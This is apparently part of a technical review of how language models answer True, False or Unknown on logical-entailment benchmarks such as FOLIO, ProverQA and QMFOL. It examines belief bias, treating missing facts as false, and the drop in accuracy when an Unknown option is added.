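The 2022 paper that introduced FOLIO tested several models with eight solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 got a little over half of the items right, where guessing gives 33%. On the stories made from templates, which need longer chains of reasoning, it got 42.7%. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 for writing code, did best of the prompted models with 56%, but it got only 36.9% on items labeled False or Unknown because it answered True too often. A later version of the paper reports that GPT-4 got 64.2% overall and 54.0% on the False and Unknown items.

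In one story, for example, the premises include that a moth is not a butterfly, that butterflies have thin antennae, and that *Cerura vinula* is a moth. The conclusion is that *Cerura vinula* does not have thin antennae. Codex and GPT-4 answered True, but the correct answer is Unknown because no premise limits thin antennae to butterflies.

Newer results by label come from Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, who tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.3 and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Most of these are small, cheap versions of their makers' models. Each model had to list its inferences, with the premises behind each one, and then give a label. The table shows the percentage of items with each label that the five models got right, taken together:

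| Test | True items | False items | Unknown items |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO (182 items) | 81.3 | 72.2 | 91.7 |
| ProofWriter (225 items) | 82.1 | 80.3 | 99.7 |
| ProverQA, hard part (210 items) | 55.1 | 47.1 | 92.6 |

Codex and GPT-4 struggled with the labels Unknown and False, but the models tested here get Unknown right more often than any other label. On ProofWriter, they gave one unsupported answer in 375 attempts.

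The models scored 92.6% on the Unknown items in the hard ProverQA set, and a good deal of that score comes from how often they answered Unknown. They gave that answer on 62.5% of all the hard items, although it was correct for only a third, and on 47.4% of the items that the premises settle. Answering Unknown at random at the same rate would have scored 62.5% on the Unknown items, so the models could tell the two kinds of item apart to some extent.

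Requiring the models to list inferences might have made them less likely to give a definite answer, but their labels were about as accurate overall as when Canoğlu and Qara asked for a short explanation in ordinary prose. Accuracy differed by at most 1.4 points on any test.

Asking for that explanation made little difference either. When the models explained themselves first instead of giving only a label, average accuracy rose from 80.0% to 80.9% on FOLIO and fell from 65.4% to 65.0% on ProverQA. This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, because most of the five models were already reasoning before they replied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which ran on its default settings, was the exception, and its accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 53.3% to 72.9%.

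When Huang and colleagues tested models on FOLIO's formulas without written reasoning, the stronger models' unsupported answers showed no clear lean towards True or False. GPT-5.2 gave eight unsupported answers, three True and five False, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave thirteen, nine True and four False. With so few errors, this difference in direction could easily be chance.

### Have the best models reached the ceiling?

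GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro get almost every Unknown item right on QMFOL, and longer chains of rules barely affect their overall accuracy, so the test no longer separates strong models well. The easy part of ProverQA is also becoming less useful for comparing strong models. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports 96.5% for Qwen3.5-27B without solved examples, compared with 71.0% for the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B, though these scores cover all labels, not just Unknown.

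The five models in Canoğlu and Qara's study still have plenty of room to improve on the hard part of ProverQA. It is unclear from these results how much the strongest models could improve. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released stronger models since Zheng and colleagues ran their tests, and none of the figures above cover them.

A model's reasoning can also be weaker than a near-perfect score on labels suggests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares a task that requires only a yes or no answer with a version that also requires a justification. The top seven models were nearly perfect on the first version and a little worse on the second. OpenAI's o3 scored 10 points lower when it had to justify its answers. The same gap could exist for Unknown items, since a model can answer Unknown without checking all the rules.

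Some of FOLIO's labels are wrong, so even a flawless reasoner would score below 100%. For *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers trained in logic checked the validation split, which most researchers use for testing. They corrected 17 labels, or 8.4%, and found that about 2% of the items need background knowledge that the text doesn't state. If the corrections are right, a flawless reasoner would score about 92% on the original labels. A model that scored well above that would probably have seen the answers, which have been public for years.

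Canoğlu and Qara left out 22 FOLIO items with known faults, but that didn't remove all the bad labels. They examined five randomly drawn cases in their error analysis and believe one is mislabeled. Their models gave an "unsupported" answer on 8.3% of Unknown items, and some of those answers may therefore be right.

Another way to estimate the ceiling is to check how often a logic program, without a language model, agrees with the labels. *TANSAR* (2026) reports agreement on 187 of 199 FOLIO items (94%) and on all 600 ProofWriter items it tried. The full agreement on ProofWriter doesn't show that the labels are correct, because the program applies the rules forwards from the facts, the same method that produced the labels. It would therefore repeat any mistakes like the one about the lion that chases itself.

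QMFOL's labels are probably more accurate. The hand check of 50 items couldn't rule out an error rate of almost 6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with 99.0% of the labels, which would be surprising if 6% of them were wrong. Zheng and colleagues also generated the items themselves and tested models that already existed, so those models can't have learned the answers in training. The items are now public, so newer models could have trained on them.

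## Do unsupported answers come from outside knowledge?

A model may answer True about Dickinson's schools because it uses outside knowledge of where Westminster School is or because it applies Edinburgh's location to both schools. It may answer False because it treats whatever the text leaves out as untrue. An experimenter can separate these causes by keeping the logical form fixed and changing only the content.

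For the Dickinson item, it is enough to change the name of one school. Suppose an experimenter replaces Westminster School with Phillips Exeter Academy, a well-known school in the United States, and then with the invented Tarrow School. The premises never give the school's location, so the right answer is Unknown each time. The wrong answers depend on what the model is doing:

| What the model does | Westminster School | Phillips Exeter Academy | Tarrow School |
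|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the premises | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Adds what it knows about the school | True | False | Unknown |
| Treats silence as denial | False | False | False |
| Applies Edinburgh's location to both schools | True | True | True |

Real models are less consistent than this, so an experimenter has to compare rates across many items. Most of the experiments below use only part of this design.

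### Conclusions a model already believes

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, ran the experiment that later work builds on. They used Levy/Holt, a collection of sentence pairs in which both sentences name the same two things and differ only in the words connecting them. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They kept the pairs where the entailment holds in only one direction. The test set has 1,784 pairs, half of them entailed.

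The researchers first asked each model, without any premise, whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", they called the conclusion *attested*, meaning that the model's training text probably supported it. Then they replaced the original premise with a random one about the same two things, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". This premise doesn't show that Bush was a politician, so a model that still answers "entailed" is giving an unsupported answer.

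GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailed" for 41.3% of the attested conclusions, which it already treated as true, and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. Those two models had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions, so the effect must arise during text-prediction training. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes the effect from the surface clues that a model can learn from a flawed dataset.

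Some "entailed" answers counted as mistakes were correct. McKenna and colleagues checked the random premises by hand and found that 9.6% entailed the conclusion and another 3.8% were unclear, so even a perfect model would answer "entailed" about one time in ten. These chance entailments may be more common among attested conclusions, since a vague statement like "India exports rice" is both easy to prove and likely to appear in training text. But they would have to be much more common there to explain a gap of 22.5 points.

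A second experiment kept the original premises but changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if India becomes Helsinki and rice becomes Granny Smith apples. A model that relied only on the premises would give the same answers as before. The table shows the percentage of pairs that GPT-3.5 labeled "entailed". The last column is calculated from the published precision and the even split between the two kinds of pair.

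| Names in the pair | Entailed pairs | Pairs that are not entailed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.3 | 56 |
| "Location X", "food Y" | 75.7 | 41 |
| Rare real names | 66.5 | 35 |
| Common real names | 55.3 | 25 |

McKenna and colleagues emphasize the 37-point drop in the first column, but the second column fell almost as much, by 31 points. GPT-3.5 became only slightly worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. Mainly, it answered "entailed" less often for both kinds once it no longer recognized the statement, as one would expect if recognition had made that answer more likely.

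Common names lowered the figures more than rare ones did. McKenna and colleagues conclude that the more often something appears in a model's training data, the worse the model is at drawing new inferences about it. The model may also have learned enough about Helsinki to rate it as an unlikely exporter of apples.

The models might use outside knowledge because the question, as an ordinary reader would understand it, seems to allow it. McKenna and colleagues tested this explanation by telling GPT-3.5 to "Ignore the veracity of these statements." The rate of false "entailed" answers fell slightly, from 41.3% to 39.0% for attested conclusions and from 18.8% to 17.6% for the rest, which left the gap between the two groups almost unchanged.

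The experiment's scoring doesn't separate Unknown from False. The models chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, but neutral and contradiction counted as the same answer. A model that labeled the premise about living in Texas a *contradiction* of Bush being a politician got full credit. The results therefore measure unsupported True answers, but not how often models treat missing information as a contradiction.

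### A habit that needs no facts

Remembered facts also don't explain all the unsupported True answers in this experiment. Specific words tend to be rarer than general ones, and specific claims tend to entail general ones, as "sprint" entails "run". A model can therefore do fairly well by answering "entailed" whenever the premise uses the rarer expression. McKenna and colleagues tested for this shortcut with random premises and with names replaced by placeholders such as "location X", which left almost no facts to recall. The three models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailed" when the premise's wording was rarer than the conclusion's.

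Another of their results gives an idea of how much memory matters. They split the original pairs into those where attestation happens to point to the right answer and those where it points to the wrong one, then scored the models on a scale where guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 100:

| Model | Original names: points right | Original names: points wrong | Masked names: points right | Masked names: points wrong |
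|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Masking the names removed 69% of the gap for LLaMA and 76% for PaLM, but only 35% for GPT-3.5. Without the names, GPT-3.5 classified just two of the conclusions as true, so facts about particular people and places can't explain the remaining 48-point gap in its scores. Something else about the attested conclusions, perhaps their general wording, must have led it to accept them.

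### Do later models do the same?

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-premise test on four newer models whose weights anyone can download. They report the difference between the "entailed" rates for attested and other conclusions, in percentage points. They gave each model four solved examples, either with plain answers or with step-by-step explanations:

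| Model | Plain examples | Explained examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 |

GPT-3.5's difference was 22.5 points, but it chose among three answers and these models chose between two, so the comparison is loose. The effect clearly persisted in models newer than those from 2023. Examples with explanations reduced it by 17% to 42%, with the smallest reduction in the largest model. Cheng and colleagues also trained the models against the bias, and a later section covers that training along with other remedies.

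All four models are weak by the standards of late 2026. The closest evidence on stronger models is the topic comparison in QMFOL. The topic made little difference to GPT-5.4 with high reasoning and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so outside knowledge can't have caused many of their errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning on did much worse in mathematics than in the other topics. If it had done as well there, it would have made 47% fewer errors on the whole test. This figure is a rough estimate of how much the content mattered for that model. It covers all three labels and includes errors on faulty items like the one about Mersenne numbers.

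PrOntoQA, the test with invented categories such as zumpuses, also has versions with true or false statements about real categories. In the 2022 paper, the strongest GPT-3 model scored about the same on the invented and false versions, and higher on the true one. True content can therefore raise scores on items that have a proof. But the test has no Unknown items, so it doesn't show whether outside knowledge also leads to unsupported answers.

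### Believable and unbelievable syllogisms

Psychologists were studying a similar effect in people long before language models existed. They call it *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. According to *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models often endorsed invalid arguments because their conclusions seemed believable.

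Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. One syllogism concludes that roses are flowers from the premises that all flowers need water and that roses need water. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because many other things need water too. The models had to answer "correct" if the conclusion followed from the premises and "incorrect" if it didn't.

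Poddar and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on items where logic and believability agree (the conclusion is valid and believable, or invalid and unbelievable) with its accuracy on items where they conflict. Accuracy was 10.8 points higher on average when logic and believability agreed. Twelve of the 14 models showed this gap, which ranged from 0.8 points for GPT-OSS-20B to 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B. The other two models were more accurate when logic and believability conflicted.

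These figures look like a direct measure of belief bias, but a model can get a large gap without any beliefs. The published totals imply the following numbers of items:

| | Believable | Unbelievable or nonsense |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | 18 | 58 |
| **Invalid** | 20 | 64 |

A program that always answers "incorrect" gets 64 of the 82 items right where logic and belief agree (78%), and 20 of the 78 where they conflict (26%). Its gap is 52 points, larger than any model's. More generally, let r be the share of valid items that a model accepts and s the share of invalid items that it rejects. If neither share depends on believability, then

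gap = (64/82 − 20/78) × (s − r) ≈ 0.52 × (s − r).

Llama 3.2 3B accepted 16.2% of the valid syllogisms and rejected about 98% of the invalid ones. The formula predicts a 43-point gap for this model, so its tendency to answer "incorrect" could account for nearly all of its 46.9-point gap. Across the 14 models, the formula predicts an average gap of about 7 points, which leaves about 4 of the 10.8 points for believability to explain.

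For some models, the correction raises the gap. Gemma 3 27B accepts 93.1% of the valid items and more than half of the invalid ones. With that habit, a model unaffected by believability would have a gap of about −25 points. Gemma's gap is −13.7, so believability seems to have raised it by about 11 points, although a negative gap alone looks like the opposite of belief bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite leans only slightly towards "incorrect", and this habit explains only about 2 points of its 12.5-point gap.

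The remaining 4 points are probably a low estimate, because the formula attributes a model's whole tendency to answer "incorrect" to habit. Disbelief may explain part of that tendency, since three quarters of the conclusions are unbelievable or nonsense.

The same study includes a comparison that avoids this problem. It repeats each syllogism with made-up words, replacing "calculators" and "machines" with "blargs" and "zimons" but keeping the logic the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to both versions 99.2% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 97.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 75.6%. Content therefore made almost no difference to the first two models' answers. Some of Llama 3.1 8B's changes may be reasoning errors rather than effects of outside knowledge.

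In 2025, Kim, Valentino and Freitas looked for the effect inside models. Poddar and colleagues summarize that study as showing that beliefs contaminate the mechanisms models use for syllogisms. If that is right, it may be hard to switch off a model's knowledge without harming its reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues studied how belief can block a supported answer. BIS Reasoning 1.0 has 5,000 syllogisms in Japanese, all of them valid and all with conclusions that contradict common beliefs. The right answer is always "yes". These are some of the results:

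| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, medium reasoning effort | 99.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 99.6 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium reasoning effort | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 |
| GPT-5-nano, minimum reasoning effort | 69.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus (2024) | 7.2 |

GPT-5-nano improved by 30 points when it reasoned for longer. Qwen3-32B scored 99.1% with reasoning on, without needing to reason for longer. A program that always says "yes" would score 100% on this test, so we can't tell from a higher score whether a model has become better at logic or only readier to say "yes". Nguyen and colleagues also ran some models on a second set of syllogisms. Claude 3 Opus scored 61.1% on that set, so its very low score on BIS may be partly due to how the BIS items were written.

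Tests with only two answers give indirect evidence about when models answer Unknown. In the study of 14 models, "incorrect" covers both conclusions that the premises rule out and conclusions they leave open. A model that accepts the argument about roses makes the same mistake as one that answers True about Dickinson's schools. But when a model answers "incorrect", we can't tell whether it would have chosen Unknown or False if given three labels. In the Japanese test, every error is a rejected proof, which might have been an unwarranted Unknown with three labels.

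### When silence counts as "no"

To test whether models treat silence as denial, an experimenter can leave the facts alone and change only what the text indicates about their completeness. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give an example about a conference called MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper there had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. The model sees a list of titles, none of which contains the phrase, with one of three descriptions:

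- The list is the official index of the whole conference. The answer is "no".
- The list is the top 20 results of a keyword search. The answer is Unknown.
- The list is the official index of the main track. The answer is Unknown, because a paper in another track might have the phrase.

In the first case, the description provides the premise that every paper at the conference is on the list. Together with the titles, this entails that no paper has the phrase in its title, so the answer "no" doesn't require a special convention about missing information. The other descriptions don't provide that premise.

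Min and colleagues built 2,500 pairs of this kind in five areas, including student records and medical contraindications. One version of each pair has a complete record and the other doesn't, and the question and facts are identical. The facts come from synthetic worlds, so a model can't have learned them in training. The table shows the results in percent, first with no guidance, then with the rule explained, and then with step-by-step reasoning as well:

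| Model | Prompt | "No" where Unknown is right | Unknown where "no" is right | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | No guidance | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
| | Rule | 26.9 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 27.9 | 4.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No guidance | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| | Rule | 13.3 | 19.6 | 67.1 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 12.4 | 7.8 | 79.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | No guidance | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |
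| | Rule | 44.6 | 5.4 | 50.5 |
| | Rule and reasoning | 24.8 | 4.9 | 70.9 |

Without guidance, all three models made far more unjustified denials than unjustified Unknowns. Explaining the rule reduced the denials, but it made Haiku and Gemma answer Unknown more often when the record was complete. Reasoning then lowered the rate of these unjustified Unknowns for all three models. Telling Qwen to answer Unknown when in doubt reduced its unjustified denials to 13.0% but raised its unjustified Unknowns to 30.6%.

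The models had the most trouble when the text hinted at how complete the record was only through the kind of source it came from. With the four prompts that Min and colleagues break down this way, the models were right on 82% to 100% of the complete versions but at most 28% of the partial ones, because they answered "no" to nearly everything. These items do require outside knowledge, but it is knowledge of which kinds of source usually list everything, not of facts like a school's location. A strict reader might refuse to assume even that, but would then answer Unknown to both versions, while the models rarely answered Unknown to either.

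The problem also appears with real documents. Min and colleagues showed the models titles from the proceedings of language-technology conferences and chose a phrase that none of those titles contained. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, Haiku correctly answered Unknown for 98.1% of lists that covered only one of the two collections in question, but for 27.8% of lists that gave only some of the titles from both. Gemma's figures were 93.6% and 3.4%.

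### When the rule is spelled out

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) leaves less to interpretation because its prompts state how to treat missing facts. One item includes the fact that Service F passed its unit tests and the rule that a service may deploy if it has passed its tests and has approval. Nothing in the item shows whether Service F has approval. The conclusion to judge is that Service F may deploy.

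Each of the 320 stories appears with three instructions. The answer here is Unknown under the open-world assumption and False under the closed-world assumption. The third instruction mixes the two by listing certain properties as complete. A missing statement about a listed property is false, and any other missing statement is unknown.

The six models rarely treated a missing fact as false when the prompt told them that any unstated fact could be true or false. The weakest model answered 87.2% of the items with that prompt correctly. The given facts settle the answer to some of these items, but even if all of the model's errors were on the 192 items where "Unknown" is correct, it would have missed only 21% of them.

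The mixed instruction was harder. These are the percentages of correct answers where the text left the conclusion open:

| Model | Property listed as complete (answer: False) | Property not listed (answer: Unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.2 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 100.0 |
| Mistral Small | 31.6 | 31.3 |
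| Llama 4 Scout | 4.5 | 52.4 |

DeepSeek's models and Mistral Medium never denied anything they should have left open, but they often answered Unknown when the instruction called for False. The same tendency appeared when the models had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for more information in 21.8% of the cases where the completeness rule already justified a denial.

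Some of the difficulty may come from the items themselves. Suppose the list of complete properties includes permission to deploy but not approval. The label is then False, because the facts and the rule don't yield permission. But a careful reader could object that Service F may have an unrecorded approval, in which case the rule would let it deploy. To accept False, she has to reason backward and conclude that Service F has no approval, although the instructions leave approval open. That conclusion is consistent, but Belardinelli and colleagues don't use this backward step to compute their labels. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that a model can still follow the rule as written.

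Mistral Small and Llama 4 Scout did worse than a program that ignores the list. If such a program answers False with some fixed probability and Unknown otherwise, its two scores add up to 100%. Mistral Small's add up to 63% and Llama 4 Scout's to 57%. Models could get results like these if they checked whether the missing condition is on the list, instead of whether the conclusion is.

Min and colleagues found too many denials, while Belardinelli and colleagues found too many Unknowns. They tested different models, but the prompts probably contributed to the difference too. Once Min and colleagues explained the rule to Claude Haiku 4.5, it also gave more unjustified Unknowns than unjustified denials. Treating silence as denial therefore seems to be a default that a clear instruction can largely override, at least when the model doesn't also have to work out how complete the record is.

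### Errors with nothing to remember

Another way to rule out outside facts is to use invented names, since a model's errors can't come from memories of things that don't exist. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses generated conversations about things with names like "Kitylu" and "Atool". The model starts with some general rules, receives new facts one at a time, and after each one answers the same question with yes, no or unknown. In the part about rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 got 64.3% of these answers right in easy conversations and 55.1% in hard ones.

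In these conversations, a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, so they don't test strict entailment. For example, learning that a bird is a penguin overturns the conclusion that it flies. The accuracy figures also cover all three answers. Still, they show that a model can do badly on such questions even when it has no relevant outside knowledge to use.

Sadhu and colleagues also found that nearly all nine models handled new facts better when the facts supported their previous answer than when they undermined it. A model can therefore favor a conclusion because it gave that conclusion earlier in the conversation, rather than because it learned it in training. When a model keeps giving a believable conclusion, experimenters should rule out this explanation, for instance by asking each question in a new conversation.

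Some False answers may come from a preference for the word "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, had four models answer the same questions both with yes or no and by choosing between two lettered options that spelled out those answers. All four, including GPT-4o, leaned more towards the negative answer when they had to say yes or no.

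The lean was strongest on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge. Offering an "I don't know" option generally reduced it, while step-by-step reasoning tended to increase it. So a model might answer False on an item about an invented school because of this lean, and not because it believes something about the school or treats the text as complete.

### How much does each cause explain?

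A model that treats whatever the text leaves out as false will answer False for a plain conclusion such as "the loaf is seeded". The share of False among the unsupported answers on QMFOL therefore gives a rough limit on how many came from this mistake. False made up 5% of the unsupported answers from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and 12% of those from Qwen3.5-27B. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it made up 50% with reasoning off and 64% with reasoning on.

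Treating unstated claims as false can explain very few of GPT-5.4's errors, but up to about half or two thirds of DeepSeek's. These limits are inexact because the same error leads to True instead of False when the conclusion is negative. For example, if a text never mentions Mersenne numbers, a reader who treats unstated claims as false will accept that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The limits are probably too high, since a mistake in a long chain of rules can also lead to False.

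The two likely causes of DeepSeek's errors can overlap in these figures, because some of its False answers may come from mathematical facts. Content accounts for up to 47% of its errors with reasoning on. Neither cause seems to explain many of GPT-5.4's errors with reasoning off, because it did about as well on mathematics items as on university items and hardly ever answered False to an Unknown item. Faulty logic, such as reading a rule backwards, is the best remaining explanation for most of its unsupported True answers.

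Outside knowledge therefore causes some unsupported answers, but its share differs greatly between models. It was large for the models of 2023 on sentences about famous people and places, and it looks small for the strongest models of early 2026 on artificial rules. But the tests differ as much as the models do, because a model can remember far more about a real person, company or law than about a rule about loaves. Running the random-premise test on current frontier models would show whether the improvement carries over to questions about real people, companies and laws.

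### Showing that a model used a particular fact

All of these results concern groups of items. To show that a model answered True about Dickinson because it knew where Westminster School is, an experimenter first has to establish that the model knows the school's location. Song and colleagues check this kind of knowledge carefully for yes-or-no questions. They give the model no supporting text and let it choose between a statement, its negation and "I don't know". They repeat this with the options in three different orders and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer each time. They then sort the remaining questions by whether the model was right, was wrong or chose "I don't know".

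Questions about facts the model gets wrong are especially useful. Suppose the model places a British school in Canada, and it answers False when that school replaces Westminster in the Dickinson item. That answer fits the model's error, and neither the premises nor the school's true location would have led to it. The evidence that the answer comes from outside the premises is stronger still if the model answers Unknown about schools it can't place.

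The next test is the change of names from the start of this section. A shift from True for Westminster School to Unknown for Tarrow School suggests that the model is using outside knowledge, but it might just be more likely to answer True about anything famous. Phillips Exeter Academy is also famous, so a shift to False for that school suggests that the model is using outside knowledge of its location. Repeating each version several times would guard against chance, and using several schools in each country would guard against the effect of any one name.

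Researchers who can edit a model's internals could also change the location it has stored for Westminster School while leaving the Dickinson item unchanged. If the answer then changed from True to False, and editing unrelated facts had no such effect, the stored location must have contributed to the original answer.

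## Why do models say "Unknown" when the premises settle the answer?

A model that answers Unknown when the premises settle the answer may have failed to find a proof, or it may have been able to work out the answer but picked Unknown because the question offered it. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that the second explanation covers many cases. In the October 2026 version of their paper, they describe ten experiments on the effect of adding an unnecessary Unknown option to a question.

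### Adding an option that is never right

Ling and colleagues drew 500 items from FLD, the computer-generated test, and 500 from FOLIO. The correct answer was True for half of each set and False for the other half, so Unknown was never correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every item twice, once with only True and False as options and once with Unknown as a third, and wrote out their reasoning both times.

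With Unknown as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models answered Unknown 34.5% of the time. Ling and colleagues call this *abstention inflation*. The models chose Unknown on 85.1% of a separate set of items where it was correct, so they weren't choosing it at random. When the researchers retested the models three times on the affected items, the models answered Unknown all three times on 66.1% of them.

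Replacing "Unknown" with "Indeterminate" or "I don't know" made no significant difference. Even when the third option was an irrelevant word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it nearly as often, differing by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that the presence of an extra option triggers the effect, not its meaning.

That goes too far, because the FLD prompt still asked whether the conclusion was true, false or "undetermined", and the FOLIO prompt had "uncertain" in the same place. A model that judged a conclusion undetermined could say so only by choosing the meaningless option. One model explained in its reply that it would use "Cerulean" "as a placeholder for uncertainty". To show that a meaningless option attracts answers by itself, the researchers would have to take those words out of the prompts too.

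The effect may also be larger or smaller in the models most people use. Ling and colleagues ran the three commercial models on a partner company's servers and report that these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

### How many of the lost answers were guesses?

On a test with only True and False as answers, a model that can't solve an item has to guess, and it will be right about half the time. If Unknown is also an option, the model can choose it instead of guessing, which lowers its accuracy even though its reasoning is no worse. *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the “Don’t Know” Response Option*, a paper on tests of people's knowledge of autism, explains that test makers often include a "don't know" option to reduce random guessing, although critics object that it hides partial knowledge.

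The following calculation is not Ling and colleagues' own, but it needs only their published scores. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, with an even chance of being right. Its accuracy with two options is then

A = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2A − 1.

If the model answers Unknown on exactly the items where it would have guessed, its accuracy with three options should be k. The table compares this prediction with the measured scores, in percent:

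| Test and model | Correct with two options (A) | Predicted with three (2A − 1) | Measured with three | Answered Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLD, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.4 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 42.4 |
| FLD, GPT-5.4-nano | 61.9 | 23.8 | 23.2 | 69.4 |
| FLD, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.5 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 38.6 |
| FOLIO, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.0 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 |
| FOLIO, GPT-5.4-nano | 84.2 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 22.2 |
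| FOLIO, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 88.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 |

Every prediction is within four points of the measured score. The average predicted drop is 20.7 points, and Ling and colleagues found a drop of 19.8. Most of the drop could therefore come from guesses that turned into "Unknown" answers.

*Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, a review of scoring methods, dates the formula to 1920, in the form "right minus wrong". Its main objection is that the formula allows only for complete knowledge or blind guessing, whereas models also make confident mistakes. With Unknown available, they still gave the opposite of the correct answer on 5% to 7% of the items, and those answers were probably not guesses. If a share m of the items are confident mistakes, then k = 2A − 1 + m. The models then fall about 5 points short of what they knew, on average, so roughly 5 of the 19.8 points are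 known answers that they gave up. These make up about 15% of their Unknown answers.

A regression in Ling and colleagues' appendix supports the same conclusion. Across the six rows of the table, accuracy fell by 5.6 points for every 10-point increase in Unknown answers. Accuracy would fall by 5 points if Unknown replaced only pure guesses, and by 10 if it replaced only answers the model knew.

### Evidence that models knew some of the answers

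Ling and colleagues' best evidence comes from rerunning the items that a model had answered Unknown and making it choose between True and False. The models got 66.1% of these right, clearly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues apply the same formula to this score and get a known share of about 32%, twice the estimate above.

The results varied a lot. GPT-5.4-nano got only 52.5% right on FLD, no better than chance, although it had the largest drop in accuracy there. The highest score by any model on any test was 83.4%.

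Besides removing one option, the rerun also showed the model its earlier reply, followed by a message telling it to pay more attention and assuring it that the item "can be reasoned out". A second attempt with that encouragement may find a proof that the first missed. The score would then reflect what the model can do with more work, rather than what it had worked out when it answered Unknown.

A lean towards one label could raise the score as well. If two thirds of the items answered Unknown were False items, a model could get 66% on the rerun by always answering False. The overall score doesn't rule this out, and one of Ling and colleagues' own examples shows how it might happen. The premises, slightly simplified, are:

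- All iPhones are phones.
- Every employee earns a wage, and everyone who earns a wage is human.
- Jack is an employee or earns a wage.
- Jack is either a human or a phone.

The conclusion, that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, is False if "either a human or a phone" excludes being both, because Jack must be human. GPT-5.4-nano wrote that nothing forces Jack to be an iPhone, since he could be human, and answered "Uncertain". This reasoning shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow, and "Uncertain" is the right label for that, but Ling and colleagues read it as a refutation that should have led the model to answer "False". When the model had to choose between True and False, it answered False, perhaps only because the conclusion doesn't follow.

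They also looked for correct answers in the written reasoning, using a smaller language model, DeBERTa, to classify whether each text supported or contradicted the conclusion. Among the items answered Unknown, 40.6% of the texts pointed to the correct label and 37.4% to the opposite label, a difference that could easily be chance. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that this result doesn't establish on its own that the models had the answer.

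Another of their examples is more convincing. The conclusion, in FLD's usual style, is "Kendra is presidential". With two options, GPT-5.4-nano followed a chain of five facts to the correct answer, True. One step was that a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness". With Unknown available, the model wrote that no listed fact states this about the greenbottle, and stopped. It could find the proof, since it had derived this step with two options, but its reasoning the second time never reached True. The extra option may have made it stop searching early. One pair of replies can't show how common that is.

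The calculation about guesses also doesn't explain why a model that seems to guess often rarely chooses Unknown. Ling and colleagues added Unknown as a fifth option to ordinary multiple-choice questions, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average. On one of these tests, LogiQA, GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% of the questions right with four options, which implies it knew about 34% of the answers and guessed the rest. Yet when Unknown was added, the model chose it on only 5.6% of the questions, and its accuracy hardly changed.

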